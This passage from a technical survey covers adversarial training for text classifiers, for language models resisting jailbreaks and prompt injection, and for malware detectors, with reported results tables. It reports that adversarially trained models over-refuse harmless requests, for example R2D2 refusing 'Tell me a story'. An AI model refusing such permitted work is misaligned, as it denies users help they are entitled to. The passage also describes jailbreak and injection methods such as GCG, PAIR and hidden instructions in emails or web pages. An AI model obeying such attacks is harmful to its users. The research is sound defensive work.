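| Particle swarm (improves 60 versions together) | 47.2% | 20,279 |

Greedy search used about 15 times as many queries as gradient ranking and succeeded on six more reviews in every hundred. The source of the synonyms mattered much more. When Yoo and colleagues took synonyms from the HowNet dictionary instead of a table of word embeddings, greedy search's success rate rose from 39.5% to 93.2%.

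### Random versions against searched ones

A stronger attack doesn't necessarily provide better training examples. Ivgi and Berant tested this in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021), using three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), whole film reviews (IMDB), and yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (BoolQ). The attacker could replace up to 10% of the words with synonyms that passed automatic checks on grammar and meaning.

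The study compared random sampling with two searches. TextFooler, a widely used attack, ranks words by the effect of deleting them. The study's own best-first search masks each word in turn to choose which one to replace, then tests only that word's synonyms. An average IMDB review has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so the first step takes about 101 queries, compared with 350 to test every synonym of every word. During training, each attack could use up to 1,000 queries per example.

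The next table shows robust accuracy in per cent, with training time in brackets as a multiple of ordinary training. A prediction counts as robust if neither TextFooler nor best-first search could change it within 2,000 queries, so these figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 (1) | 41.2 (1) | 50.0 (1) |
| Four random versions, offline | 83.6 (3.8) | 57.0 (4.5) | 58.4 (5.1) |
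| Eight random versions, offline | 83.3 (5.4) | 60.9 (8.0) | 61.3 (9.3) |
| TextFooler, offline | 83.5 (3.0) | 49.0 (56.1) | 61.5 (8.6) |
| Best-first, offline | 84.6 (5.4) | 54.3 (60.0) | 62.3 (63.2) |
| TextFooler, online | 84.0 (3.9) | 67.4 (58.0) | 65.3 (28.1) |
| Hardest of 1,000 random versions, online | 84.9 (14.8) | 68.5 (249.3) | 66.0 (280.4) |
| Best-first, online | 85.3 (21.1) | 78.9 (270.7) | 68.7 (215.9) |

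Generating random versions offline takes no queries. On IMDB, four random versions of each review gave better robustness than offline best-first search in about a thirteenth of the time. But on BoolQ, offline TextFooler matched eight random versions in about the same time, and on SST-2, offline best-first search did slightly better than random versions. An SST-2 sentence has only about 28 allowed versions on average, so random sampling and searching often produce the same examples.

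Variety seems to explain much of the success of random versions. Training with one random version of each IMDB review gave a robust accuracy of 50.3%. When Ivgi and Berant instead added the hardest of 1,000 random versions, which took a thousand queries per review, robust accuracy was at most 52.9%, or 2.6 points higher. Using eight random versions instead of one raised it by 10.6 points without any queries. Twelve versions did no better than eight on IMDB.

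Online random sampling is slow because it scores all 1,000 versions every time, whereas a search can stop as soon as it finds an error. If ordinary training takes an hour, training on IMDB with online random sampling takes more than ten days, compared with eight hours for eight random versions offline.

None of the methods lowered clean accuracy by more than one percentage point, and all of them raised it on BoolQ. People could also still classify most of the altered texts correctly. On IMDB, they were right on 98% of the original reviews and 96% of those altered by best-first search. On BoolQ, their accuracy fell from 89% to 83.5%, so some of the models' errors there may be due to alterations that made the texts unclear.

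### Why old examples lose their value

On IMDB, training with TextFooler took almost the same time offline and online, but robust accuracy was 49.0% offline and 67.4% online. Online training with TextFooler also beat offline training with best-first search by 13 points in slightly less time, even though TextFooler is the weaker attack, reducing the ordinary model's accuracy only to 70.2%, compared with 49.9% for best-first search.

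Offline examples target the weaknesses of the model as it was before retraining. Suppose the old model classified the sentence about the charming film as positive mainly because of the word "clever". The attack replaces "clever" with "smart", and retraining teaches the new model that "smart" is positive too. The new model may then depend too heavily on "charming", which the added examples do nothing to correct. An online attack can find this new weakness at a later training step. Random versions don't target any particular model's weaknesses, so they don't go out of date in this way.

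Some of the gain from online training could come from variety, because it also shows the model different versions of the same review over time. But variety alone probably doesn't explain the 67.4%, because robust accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random versions.

When adversarial examples were generated throughout training, a stronger search also helped. Online best-first search beat online TextFooler by 11.5 points on IMDB but took 4.7 times as long to train. On BoolQ, it gained only 3.4 points and took 7.7 times as long. A developer with limited computing power might therefore do better to run a moderate attack throughout training than to run the strongest one once.

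### A faster attack

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed an attack called A2T for use in training. Deleting every word to rank its importance can take hundreds of queries on a long review. A2T instead ranks all the words with one forward and one backward pass. The importance of word i is the size of the loss gradient with respect to its embedding e<sub>i</sub>:

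$$I(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \right\rVert_1$$

The attack still replaces whole words and runs the model on the new text. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Ranking by gradient reduced this to 8,760 seconds, and using a smaller network to check that the meaning stayed the same reduced it to 5,988 seconds.

Yoo and Qi generated new examples before each epoch rather than at every training step, partly because the attack and the training don't fit together in a graphics card's memory. They trained for one ordinary epoch and three adversarial ones. For each adversarial epoch, they collected successful adversarial examples until they had 20% as many as there were examples in the training set. In a test on IMDB, collecting more didn't make the model more robust.

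Each successful adversarial example takes more attempts to find as training succeeds. A2T fooled an ordinary BERT model on 42.9% of IMDB reviews and the adversarially trained one on 12.7%, so one successful example took about 2.3 attempts at first and about eight by the end.

The trained models resisted other attacks much less well. The table shows attack success rates (%) against BERT before and after training with A2T. MR contains short film reviews, and the task in SNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

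| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE (words suggested by a language model) | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS (synonyms from the WordNet dictionary) | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
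| Particle swarm (synonyms from HowNet) | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

On IMDB, training helped against every attack. On MR and SNLI, attacks other than A2T succeeded almost as often as before, with the partial exception of particle swarm on MR. This is probably due more to A2T's strict limits on replacements than to its faster search. The other attacks can use words that A2T would reject or never consider, and a more thorough search within A2T's limits wouldn't have found those words.

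The same experiments show that testing a model on old adversarial examples can be misleading. The adversarially trained BERT model correctly classified 94.0% of a set of TextFooler examples from IMDB that had all fooled the ordinary model. When TextFooler attacked the trained model directly, it succeeded on 66.0% of reviews.

### Training and search in larger models

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, using the greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack. GCG adds ten tokens to the end of a text instead of replacing words. In each iteration, it uses the gradient to propose 128 changes to these tokens, tests them and keeps the best.

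In each training round, the developer attacks 200 texts and trains on 1,000. From the fourth round, the developer draws 800 of those 1,000 from a pool of all the attacked texts so far, favoring recent ones and those with a high loss. Each search result can then be used several times while the model trains mostly on fairly recent examples.

The attack runs for about 8 iterations at the start of training and 64 at the end, because a short attack rarely succeeds against a model that has become robust. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an attack iteration is equivalent to 131 forward passes and a training step on one text is equivalent to three. As a rough estimate from these settings, the search would take about 70 times as much computation as training in the first round and about 560 times as much in the last. The real ratio is probably lower, because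 the model can reuse its calculations for the unchanged text before the added tokens. Howe and colleagues confirm that the ratio changes between rounds but don't give a figure.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness, but more total computation because each pass through the model requires more. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But when developers double the computation for adversarial training, attackers can maintain a 2% success rate with a less than twofold increase in theirs.

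Random examples were a poor substitute here for examples found by search. Training small models on random added tokens reduced GCG's success rate only from above 95% to below 75%, and large models benefited even less. Synonym replacement offers only a few choices per word, so random versions often contain the same words an attacker would use. But ten tokens drawn from a whole vocabulary can be combined in so many ways that random combinations are unlikely to resemble the harmful ones. This may also be why random names damaged code models so much less than names chosen by gradient.

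Regardless of size, models trained on attacks that added tokens to the end of the text did not become reliably robust to attacks that added them to the beginning.

### Three kinds of training data in Bangla

Most of this research uses English, but Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, tested five pre-trained models on four Bangla sentiment datasets. The adversarial examples they added to the training data were paraphrases, back-translations (sentences translated into English and back), or examples from all the attack families together. The table shows attack success rates (%) after training, averaged over all models and datasets.

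| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Back-translation | 22.9 | 20.9 | 20.7 |
| TextFooler | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| BAE | 56.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 |

A fifth attack, which swaps single words, almost never succeeded. Training on all the attacks gave the lowest rate in every row, but the gains were small, and BAE still fooled the models more than half the time. The experiments used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

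The benchmark also has no results for the same models without adversarial training, so it can't show how much any of the three methods helped. The choice of pre-trained model mattered more than the training data. Averaged over the three methods, BAE succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64.2% against BanglishBERT, which is more specialised in Bangla.

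## Attacking embeddings instead of tokens

Even A2T, which ranks words with a single gradient, has to put whole words into the text and run the model on the result. An attack on the embeddings avoids this by moving them a short way along the gradient. Training then passes the altered vectors to the rest of the network without converting them back into text.

Write E(x) for the embeddings of a text x, with one vector per token. The attacker may add a vector δ<sub>i</sub> of length at most ε to each of them, so every token has a ball of radius ε around its embedding. The training objective is then

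$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,E(x)+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

This is the objective for images with embeddings in place of pixels, so projected gradient descent can carry out the inner search.

### Counting the passes

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares this embedding search with R2D2, which trains language models on adversarial text found with GCG. For each example, R2D2's search takes 2,565 forward passes, mostly to test candidate tokens, and 5 backward passes. The embedding search takes ten steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, R2D2's search takes about 86 times as much computation.

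On one graphics card, a weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embedding attacks. R2D2's batches were four times as large, so it took about 122 times as long per example. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed 299 times as many passes as CAPO, one of the study's two embedding methods, partly because R2D2 made 2,000 weight updates and CAPO made only 360.

A single large step made CAPO's search faster still. The model was about as robust as with ten steps but slightly less useful.

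### A harmful token outside the ball

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, a and b, and the loss near the token `array` is 1 + 0.6a + 0.8b. The attacker may move the embedding of `array` by up to 1.

| Point | Position | Distance from `array` | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| `array` | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| `values` | (−0.8, 0.3) | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Worst point in the ball | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2 |
| `ttypes` | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 3.6 |

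The search ends at (0.6, 0.8), which is not the embedding of any token. The closest token is `array` itself, so converting the result back into text would undo the attack. The most harmful token, `ttypes`, lies outside the ball, so the search never measures its loss. Since the ball and the vocabulary only partly overlap, the loss of 2 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the damage an attacker limited to real tokens can do.

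Training on the worst point may still help against `ttypes`. If it halves both slopes, to 0.3 and 0.4, the loss at `ttypes` falls from 3.6 to 2.3. But a real network isn't linear, so it could become flat inside the ball and stay just as steep outside. A radius of 3.2 would include `ttypes`, but the model would then also have to withstand a point that no text can produce, where the loss is 4.2.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect robustness beyond the ball. They study a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its input, and prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker changes those examples. The bound gets smaller as the radius used in training grows. However, the inputs in the proof are real-valued vectors that an attacker can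 change by small amounts, so the proof doesn't cover replacing one token with another.

### Training language models to refuse

Researchers first trained smaller models such as BERT on perturbed embeddings, mostly to improve accuracy on ordinary text. For chatbots, the aim is to resist *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, was the first adversarial training method to make a large language model more robust to a range of such attacks.

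Xhonneux and colleagues' main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), keeps R2D2's general objective but searches in the embeddings. Let x be a harmful request, ŷ a harmful answer, y a refusal, and δ* the perturbation in the ball that makes ŷ most likely. Let u be an ordinary request and v a good answer to it. CAT minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

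The first term makes the harmful answer less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third rewards good answers to ordinary requests, because otherwise the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything. CAPO leaves out the third term and instead keeps the model close to its original version.

The training helped against text attacks that it didn't include, even though many of them add tokens, which perturbations within a ball around the existing tokens can't do. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 40% of requests against Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 and on 10% after CAT. But it still succeeded often against the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a Gemma model with CAPO but without perturbations, it became no more robust, so the gain depends on the perturbations. They also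 report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models.

Models can also learn to refuse harmless requests. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered when asked politely, apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were commands. Common tests of knowledge didn't reveal this because they don't present questions in the chat format.

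Fu and Wang tested CAT on six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Training took 6 to 17 minutes and lowered GCG's success rate on all six, for example from 74.6% to 7.4% on Mistral-7B. However, a judge preferred Mistral's answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time before training and 16% afterward. For Qwen2.5-7B, this rate fell only from 91% to 77%.

They then added a penalty on the embedding table, based on their theory. Mistral's score rose to 29% and Vicuna-7B's rose from 37% to 65%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 46% to 30%. The new version also cut the weight of the adversarial loss to a fifth of its previous value, so the penalty may not be the reason for the improvements.

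Another way to improve CAT is to change how much each example counts, without changing the search. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) combines the losses in a batch with a LogSumExp formula, which gives the hardest examples the most weight. For CAPO on Mistral-7B, this lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44% to 21%, with a similar amount of computation for training. One version of the method lowered the rate on Llama-3-8B to 0%, but that model answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless questions.

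### Perturbing hidden states

The attack can also start deeper in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into a lower part f, which turns text into hidden states, and an upper part g, which turns those into an answer. The perturbation goes between the two:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

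The method, called LAT, uses projected gradient descent to perturb the residual stream, the set of vectors that each layer reads and adds to. The search only has to run the layers above the perturbation. A small change to the residual stream may have the same effect as rewriting the whole request, which would move many token embeddings a long way. But as with perturbed embeddings, there may be no text that produces the altered vectors.

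### MixAT: moving the centre of the ball

*MixAT* (2025) combines text attacks with embedding attacks. Half of the time, it replaces a harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase from another language model, and it then perturbs the embeddings of whichever version it is using. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases, the perturbation set is

$$\{E(x')+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\}$$

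In the two-dimensional example, this would be like putting a second ball around a token close to `ttypes`. The gradient search starts in places outside a small ball around the original request, but it is no more thorough than before.

The next table shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which at least one tested attack succeeded, followed by the percentage of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a benchmark for detecting excessive refusal.

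| Model | Undefended | CAT | MixAT | MixAT with some GCG examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 / 98.8 | 67.5 / 50.0 | 15.0 / 74.0 | 7.5 / 56.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 90.0 / 98.0 | 82.5 / 48.4 | 25.0 / 40.0 | 15.0 / 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 / 99.2 | 92.5 / 52.4 | 15.0 / 40.4 | 5.0 / 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 / 98.8 | 82.5 / 42.0 | 7.5 / 47.2 | not tested |

MixAT made the models much harder to attack than CAT did, but three of the four refused more than half of the harmless requests. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about two points at most, so they don't reflect this problem.

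Zephyr trained only on paraphrases resisted new paraphrases almost completely, but GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests. Training on paraphrases and embedding attacks in separate batches gave Zephyr a worst-case rate of 22.5%, compared with 15% for MixAT. The test used only 40 requests, so this is a difference of three requests.

LAT's results varied a lot. A published LAT version of Llama3-8B had a worst-case rate of 40%, but the MixAT team got 67.5% from one they trained with the public code.

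On two A100 graphics cards, MixAT trained Zephyr in 4 hours and CAT in 6 hours 40 minutes. MixAT was faster only because it made 300 weight updates instead of 760; each update took about 48 seconds, compared with 32 for CAT. Including examples from GCG, a token search, in a tenth of the training data raised the time on a single newer card from about 2 hours to 16. Generating all the attacks in advance on the original model saved computation but raised the worst-case rate on Llama3-8B from 25% to 52.5%, so here too, old examples become less useful as the model changes.

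### The distribution gap

Most of these methods look for a worse point near each training prompt. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that having too few training prompts is a bigger problem. A model may resist a carefully optimised attack and still answer when someone translates or rewords the request. Even a perfect search of the ball around each training prompt would miss the new prompt if it lies outside all of those balls.

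Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to generate more prompts. This kind of model can fill in any part of a text, so it can start from a harmful answer and generate prompts that might lead to it. The researchers generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 most effective and ran CAT on them. They limited the attack only by its number of steps, not by its radius.

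They prove that the average worst-case loss on generated prompts differs from that on real prompts by at most 2Mη, where M is the largest possible loss and η measures how far the generator is from the true distribution of prompts. A less accurate generator therefore gives a weaker guarantee. With M = 5 and η = 0.1, the two averages could still differ by as much as 1.

The table shows attack success rates (%) on Llama3-8B for 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark.

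| Training | GCG | Many random variations | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

DAT has by far the lowest rate in the last column, but almost all of its advantage comes from the diffusion-generated prompts. That attack generates prompts the same way DAT generates its training data, which favors DAT over the other methods. Against GCG, DAT did slightly worse than CAT. The results do show that both parts of the method matter, because the model trained on generated prompts without perturbations remained vulnerable to random variations.

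The number and quality of the training prompts also mattered. The diffusion attack succeeded 54% of the time against a model trained on one generated prompt per behaviour, and 22% of the time against a model trained on 16. Training on the 16 least effective prompts instead gave a success rate of 61%, a weaker defence than training on a single good prompt.

On Qwen2.5-14B, the worst-case rate was 18% with DAT, 75% with MixAT and 93% with CAT. With DAT, both models scored 46% for answering harmless XSTest requests, down from 66% for the original Llama and 75% for the original Qwen. The MixAT paper reports 98% for the original Llama on the same benchmark, so the two studies' refusal figures aren't comparable.

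### When embedding attacks didn't help

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads. Chen, Peng and colleagues (*SecPO*, 2026) tried using embedding attacks to train Llama-3.1-8B against prompt injection with less computation. They inserted ten adjustable vectors into each injected instruction, testing three positions and either five or ten gradient steps. After this training, fixed test attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on simple text attacks. Accuracy on a set of knowledge questions was as low as 25.9%, compared with 46.7% after training on the text attacks.

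This comparison may be unfair to embedding attacks because it used only fixed test attacks. The model with the 1.8% rate failed 89% of the time when an attacker searched for better injections, and the study doesn't report that test for the models trained on embeddings.

The researchers then made text search fast enough by running it in parallel. One language model proposes eight injections for each example, another scores the results, and the process repeats 30 times. Training took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics cards. Training with the original loss function reduced the average success rate of three search-based attacks from 89.6% to 28.2%, and a new loss function reduced it to 10.5%. Developers with enough hardware can therefore still use text search, and they can reuse the injections it finds to train other models.

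### Rounding to 0 or 1

Some malware detectors use a list of features that are each either 0 or 1. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used 22,761 features, one for each Windows system function that a program might call. The attacker may change a 0 to a 1 by adding a call but can't remove existing calls. The researchers let the features take values between 0 and 1 during the search for an attack, then rounded them at the end because a real program can't contain part of a call.

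Rounding features back to 0 or 1 can erase the whole attack. With a threshold of 0.5 and ten steps of 0.02, an absent feature can reach only 0.2, so it always rounds back to 0. The researchers therefore took 50 steps, enough to move a feature from 0 to 1.

Features that interact are harder to handle. Suppose adding either of two calls makes malware look harmless, but adding both makes it look suspicious, and the loss is 1 + a + b − 3ab, where a and b represent the two calls. Gradient ascent raises a and b together, but the loss stops rising when both reach about 1/3. Rounding at 0.5 then gives (0, 0), the original program, with a loss of 1. The search misses (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both have a loss of 2.

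*Randomised rounding* draws a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature, so a value of 1/3 becomes 1 a third of the time. In this example, it finds one of the two best attacks with a probability of 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it gives (1, 1), which has a loss of 0, the method keeps the original program. Repeating the search in every epoch gives it more chances to find the attacks that fixed rounding always misses.

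Al-Dujaili and colleagues also tested methods that use only zeros and ones throughout, including one that uses the gradient to choose a single feature to change at each step. The table shows the percentage of malware that evaded each detector. The last column gives results for an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the network's score for "harmless" instead of raising its loss.

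| Training | Fixed rounding | Randomised rounding | One feature at a time | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 21.1 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Randomised rounding | 7.0 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| One feature at a time | 99.5 | 99.5 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

Training with one-feature-at-a-time changes gave almost no protection against the other attacks, probably because 50 steps can add at most 50 calls, while the rounding methods can add thousands. Training with randomised rounding worked best. It gave the network about four times as many different malware examples as ordinary training, while fixed rounding gave 2.6 times as many. But it also raised the share of harmless programs flagged by the detector from 8.2% to 11.8%. The detector still missed 35% of malware under the earlier attack, and a stronger discrete search might find more malware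 that it misses.

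## Training malware detectors on altered files that need not run

Some malware detectors are neural networks that read a file's raw bytes instead of a list of extracted features. This simplifies the inverse feature-mapping problem, because any sequence of bytes is a possible file, but most changes to a program's bytes stop it from running. Although an attacker needs malware that still works, a defender can use altered files that don't run, as long as they are useful for training the detector.

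Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, first trained detectors on altered files that still work. They used MalConv, a network that reads up to two megabytes of a Windows program, and a collection of 278,316 files, about half of them malware. When they set the detection threshold so that 0.1% of harmless files caused a false alarm, MalConv detected 96% of unaltered malware (its *true positive rate*).

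### What a working file costs

The team defended against three attacks. The *replacement* attack exchanges instructions for equivalent ones or reorders them. The *displacement* attack moves blocks of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. The *appending* attack adds bytes to the end of the file, where they never run.

In a follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the three attacks took an average of 908, 487 and about 5 seconds per adversarial example, with up to 200 passes over each program. The first two are slow because software has to analyse the machine code, generate changes that preserve its behaviour, and keep the ones that mislead the detector. Appending bytes leaves the existing code unchanged, so it needs very little analysis.

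One epoch in the 2023 study had 55,000 batches with four altered files each, or 220,000 altered files. At the average times above, generating them would take 6.3 years of computation with the replacement attack, 3.4 years with displacement and 13 days with appending.

The team reduced this by stopping the two slow attacks after at most ten passes and removing unnecessary work from the code. With a limit of five passes, the time per file fell from 2,116 to 132 seconds for replacement and from 233 to 63 seconds for displacement. They also ran more than 140 parallel workers on 13 servers, which shortened an epoch to between one and ten days but didn't reduce the total computation.

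*Phantomware* (2026) notes that training on working files also means the developer can't control the number or variety of examples, because a search may find few or no working variants of a malware sample that evade the detector.

Developers can also generate the working files only once. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes training on gradient-based changes computed for every batch and training on working files generated in advance against the undefended detector. Like other offline examples, the pregenerated files may become less useful as the detector changes.

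### Weaker attacks as training examples

Lucas and colleagues tested each detector by attacking 100 malicious files with up to 200 passes and repeating the attacks five times. The displacement and appending attacks could enlarge a file by 1%, 3% or 5%. Unless stated otherwise, the success rates below are averages over these three size limits.

Training on random changes barely helped. Training on randomly displaced code lowered the displacement attack's success rate from 90% to 78%, whereas training on changes chosen with the detector's gradient lowered it to 13%. Random appended bytes lowered the appending attack's success rate from 84% to 79%, and bytes chosen with the gradient lowered it to 30%. Random replacements had no effect on the replacement attack, which still succeeded 26% of the time, although the team ran that training for less than half an epoch.

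Random changes didn't save much time either. Choosing changes by gradient added at most 20% to the time for displacement and appending. For replacement, the optimised gradient-guided attack was faster than the random version, taking 132 seconds per file instead of 478.

Reducing the number of passes worked much better. The next table shows the displacement attack's success rate after training on weaker versions of the same attack.

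| Passes in training | Seconds per altered file | Success of the 200-pass attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 90% |
| 1 | 28 | 30% |
| 3 | 45 | 16% |
| 5 | 63 | 13% |
| 10 | 101 | 9% |

The first pass lowered the success rate by 60 points, and the next nine lowered it by another 21 points but more than tripled the time. The team reports that the rate fell from 90% to 5% in the best case. Their follow-up lists success rates of 5%, 8% and 11% at the three budgets for the most robust detector trained on displacement, so the 5% may apply only to the smallest budget.

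Extra passes made more difference for the replacement attack, because several kinds of replacement can combine in the same piece of code. Training with one pass reduced the attack's success rate from 26% to 18%, and training with ten reduced it to 7%.

Small budgets were also sufficient for displacement. Training on displaced code that enlarged files by only 1% reduced the displacement attack's success to 20%, compared with 16% when training included all three budgets. For appended bytes, training on larger budgets made the detector much worse. Its true positive rate on unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17%, so most malware evaded it without any attack, and the appending attack's success rose to 94%.

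Robustness improved early in training, while accuracy on ordinary files took longer to recover. After 10,000 batches of displacement training, the attack succeeded 21% of the time and the true positive rate was 89.8%. After 55,000 batches, the attack's success rate had fallen to 14% and the true positive rate had risen to 94.8%. A developer can therefore use a short run to estimate how robust a detector will become, but not how accurate.

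### Robustness to other attacks

The table below shows attack success rates against the most robust detector from each kind of training, calculated from the results in Lucas and colleagues' follow-up.

| Trained on | Replacement | Displacement | Appending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files only | 26% | 90% | 83% |
| Replacement | 7% | 74% | 86% |
| Displacement | 13% | 8% | 54% |
| Appending | 19% | 65% | 35% |
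| All three | 13% | 14% | 21% |

Training on replacement gave no protection against appended bytes. Training on displacement transferred best to other attacks. It halved the replacement attack's success rate and lowered the appending attack's by 29 points. Displacement and appending both put long runs of misleading bytes into a file, which probably explains part of this transfer. When the team increased the displacement passes in training from one to ten, which made the inserted bytes more misleading, the appending attack's success rate fell from 79% to 55%.

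Training on all three attacks took an average of 66 seconds per altered file. The resulting detector resisted appended bytes better than the one trained only on appended bytes, but it was somewhat weaker against the other two attacks than the detectors trained specifically on them. It recognised 49% of malware altered in ways it had not been trained on, such as renaming or adding sections of a file, compared with 23% for the original detector.

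### Altering blocks of bytes

If a detector mainly has to learn not to rely on stretches of misleading bytes, the training files don't need to run. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues tried this with Greedy-training, which finds the bytes that most influence the detector's output, wherever they are in the file, and gives them misleading values. Training on these altered files made all three attacks less successful, but the true positive rate fell to 86% after a full epoch.

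GreedyBlock-training, the improved method from 2024, alters a file as follows:

1. Score the bytes by their influence on the detector's answer and choose between one and five influential blocks.
2. Fill the blocks with random values.
3. Move the embeddings of these bytes in the direction that raises the loss, then replace each with the closest real byte value.
4. Repeat step 3 up to ten times, stopping early if the detector gives the wrong answer.
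5. Train on the altered file with its correct label.

With a budget of 1% split into four blocks, the method overwrites 1,000 bytes per block in a 400,000-byte file. It doesn't check whether the program needs those bytes, so it avoids the code analysis that makes the replacement and displacement attacks slow.

The method also uses *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network or in its input to zero during training. This discourages the detector from relying on a few bytes. Each batch contains only one altered file, whereas Greedy-training altered half of each batch. This saves computation and gives ordinary files more influence on the weights. The team also tried budgets as small as 0.25% of the file and trained for up to three epochs.

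The next table compares the most robust detector from each method. Robustness here is 1 minus the success rate of the most successful of seven attacks. The seven are replacement, displacement at three budgets, and appending at three budgets.

| Training | Robustness | True positive rate | Time (million seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files only | 0.01 | 0.96 | – |
| Replacement | 0.06 | 0.96 | 29.48 |
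| Displacement | 0.29 | 0.93 | 10.10 |
| Appending | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| All three attacks | 0.67 | 0.91 | 14.96 |
| Greedy-training | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| GreedyBlock-training | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

GreedyBlock-training produced a more robust detector than training on all three attacks, and the detector also caught more unaltered malware. Training took 11 days instead of 173, about a sixteenth of the time. The ratio is approximate because the 173 days are the total time many workers spent generating attacks, excluding weight updates, while the 11 days are the running time of a single process, which may have used several processor cores at once.

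The share of files that withstand every attack may also be lower than 0.83. At their most successful budgets, the three kinds of attack fooled the GreedyBlock detector on 10%, 16% and 17% of files. If these were all different files, 43% would be vulnerable to at least one attack, and robust accuracy would be at most 0.57. The same calculation for the detector trained on all three attacks gives an upper limit of 0.33.

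The altered blocks seem essential. Detectors trained with dropout but without them had low robustness, and setting a large share of the input to zero tended to make detectors less robust.

GreedyBlock-training comes with no guarantee, because its perturbation set only partly overlaps the attacker's. It includes files that can't run, and it leaves out working files with small changes scattered throughout the code. The replacement attack makes scattered changes like these, but its success rate still fell from 26% to 10%.

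Changing bytes by gradient doesn't always work this well. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes adversarial training for a file classifier called Magika. At every training step, a greedy search changed up to 5, 10 or 15 individual bytes. The training helped against attacks that changed five bytes, but it helped less against attacks that changed more, and it made the classifier less accurate. The researchers considered even a small loss of accuracy serious for a system with millions of users.

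### Choosing the best of 375 detectors

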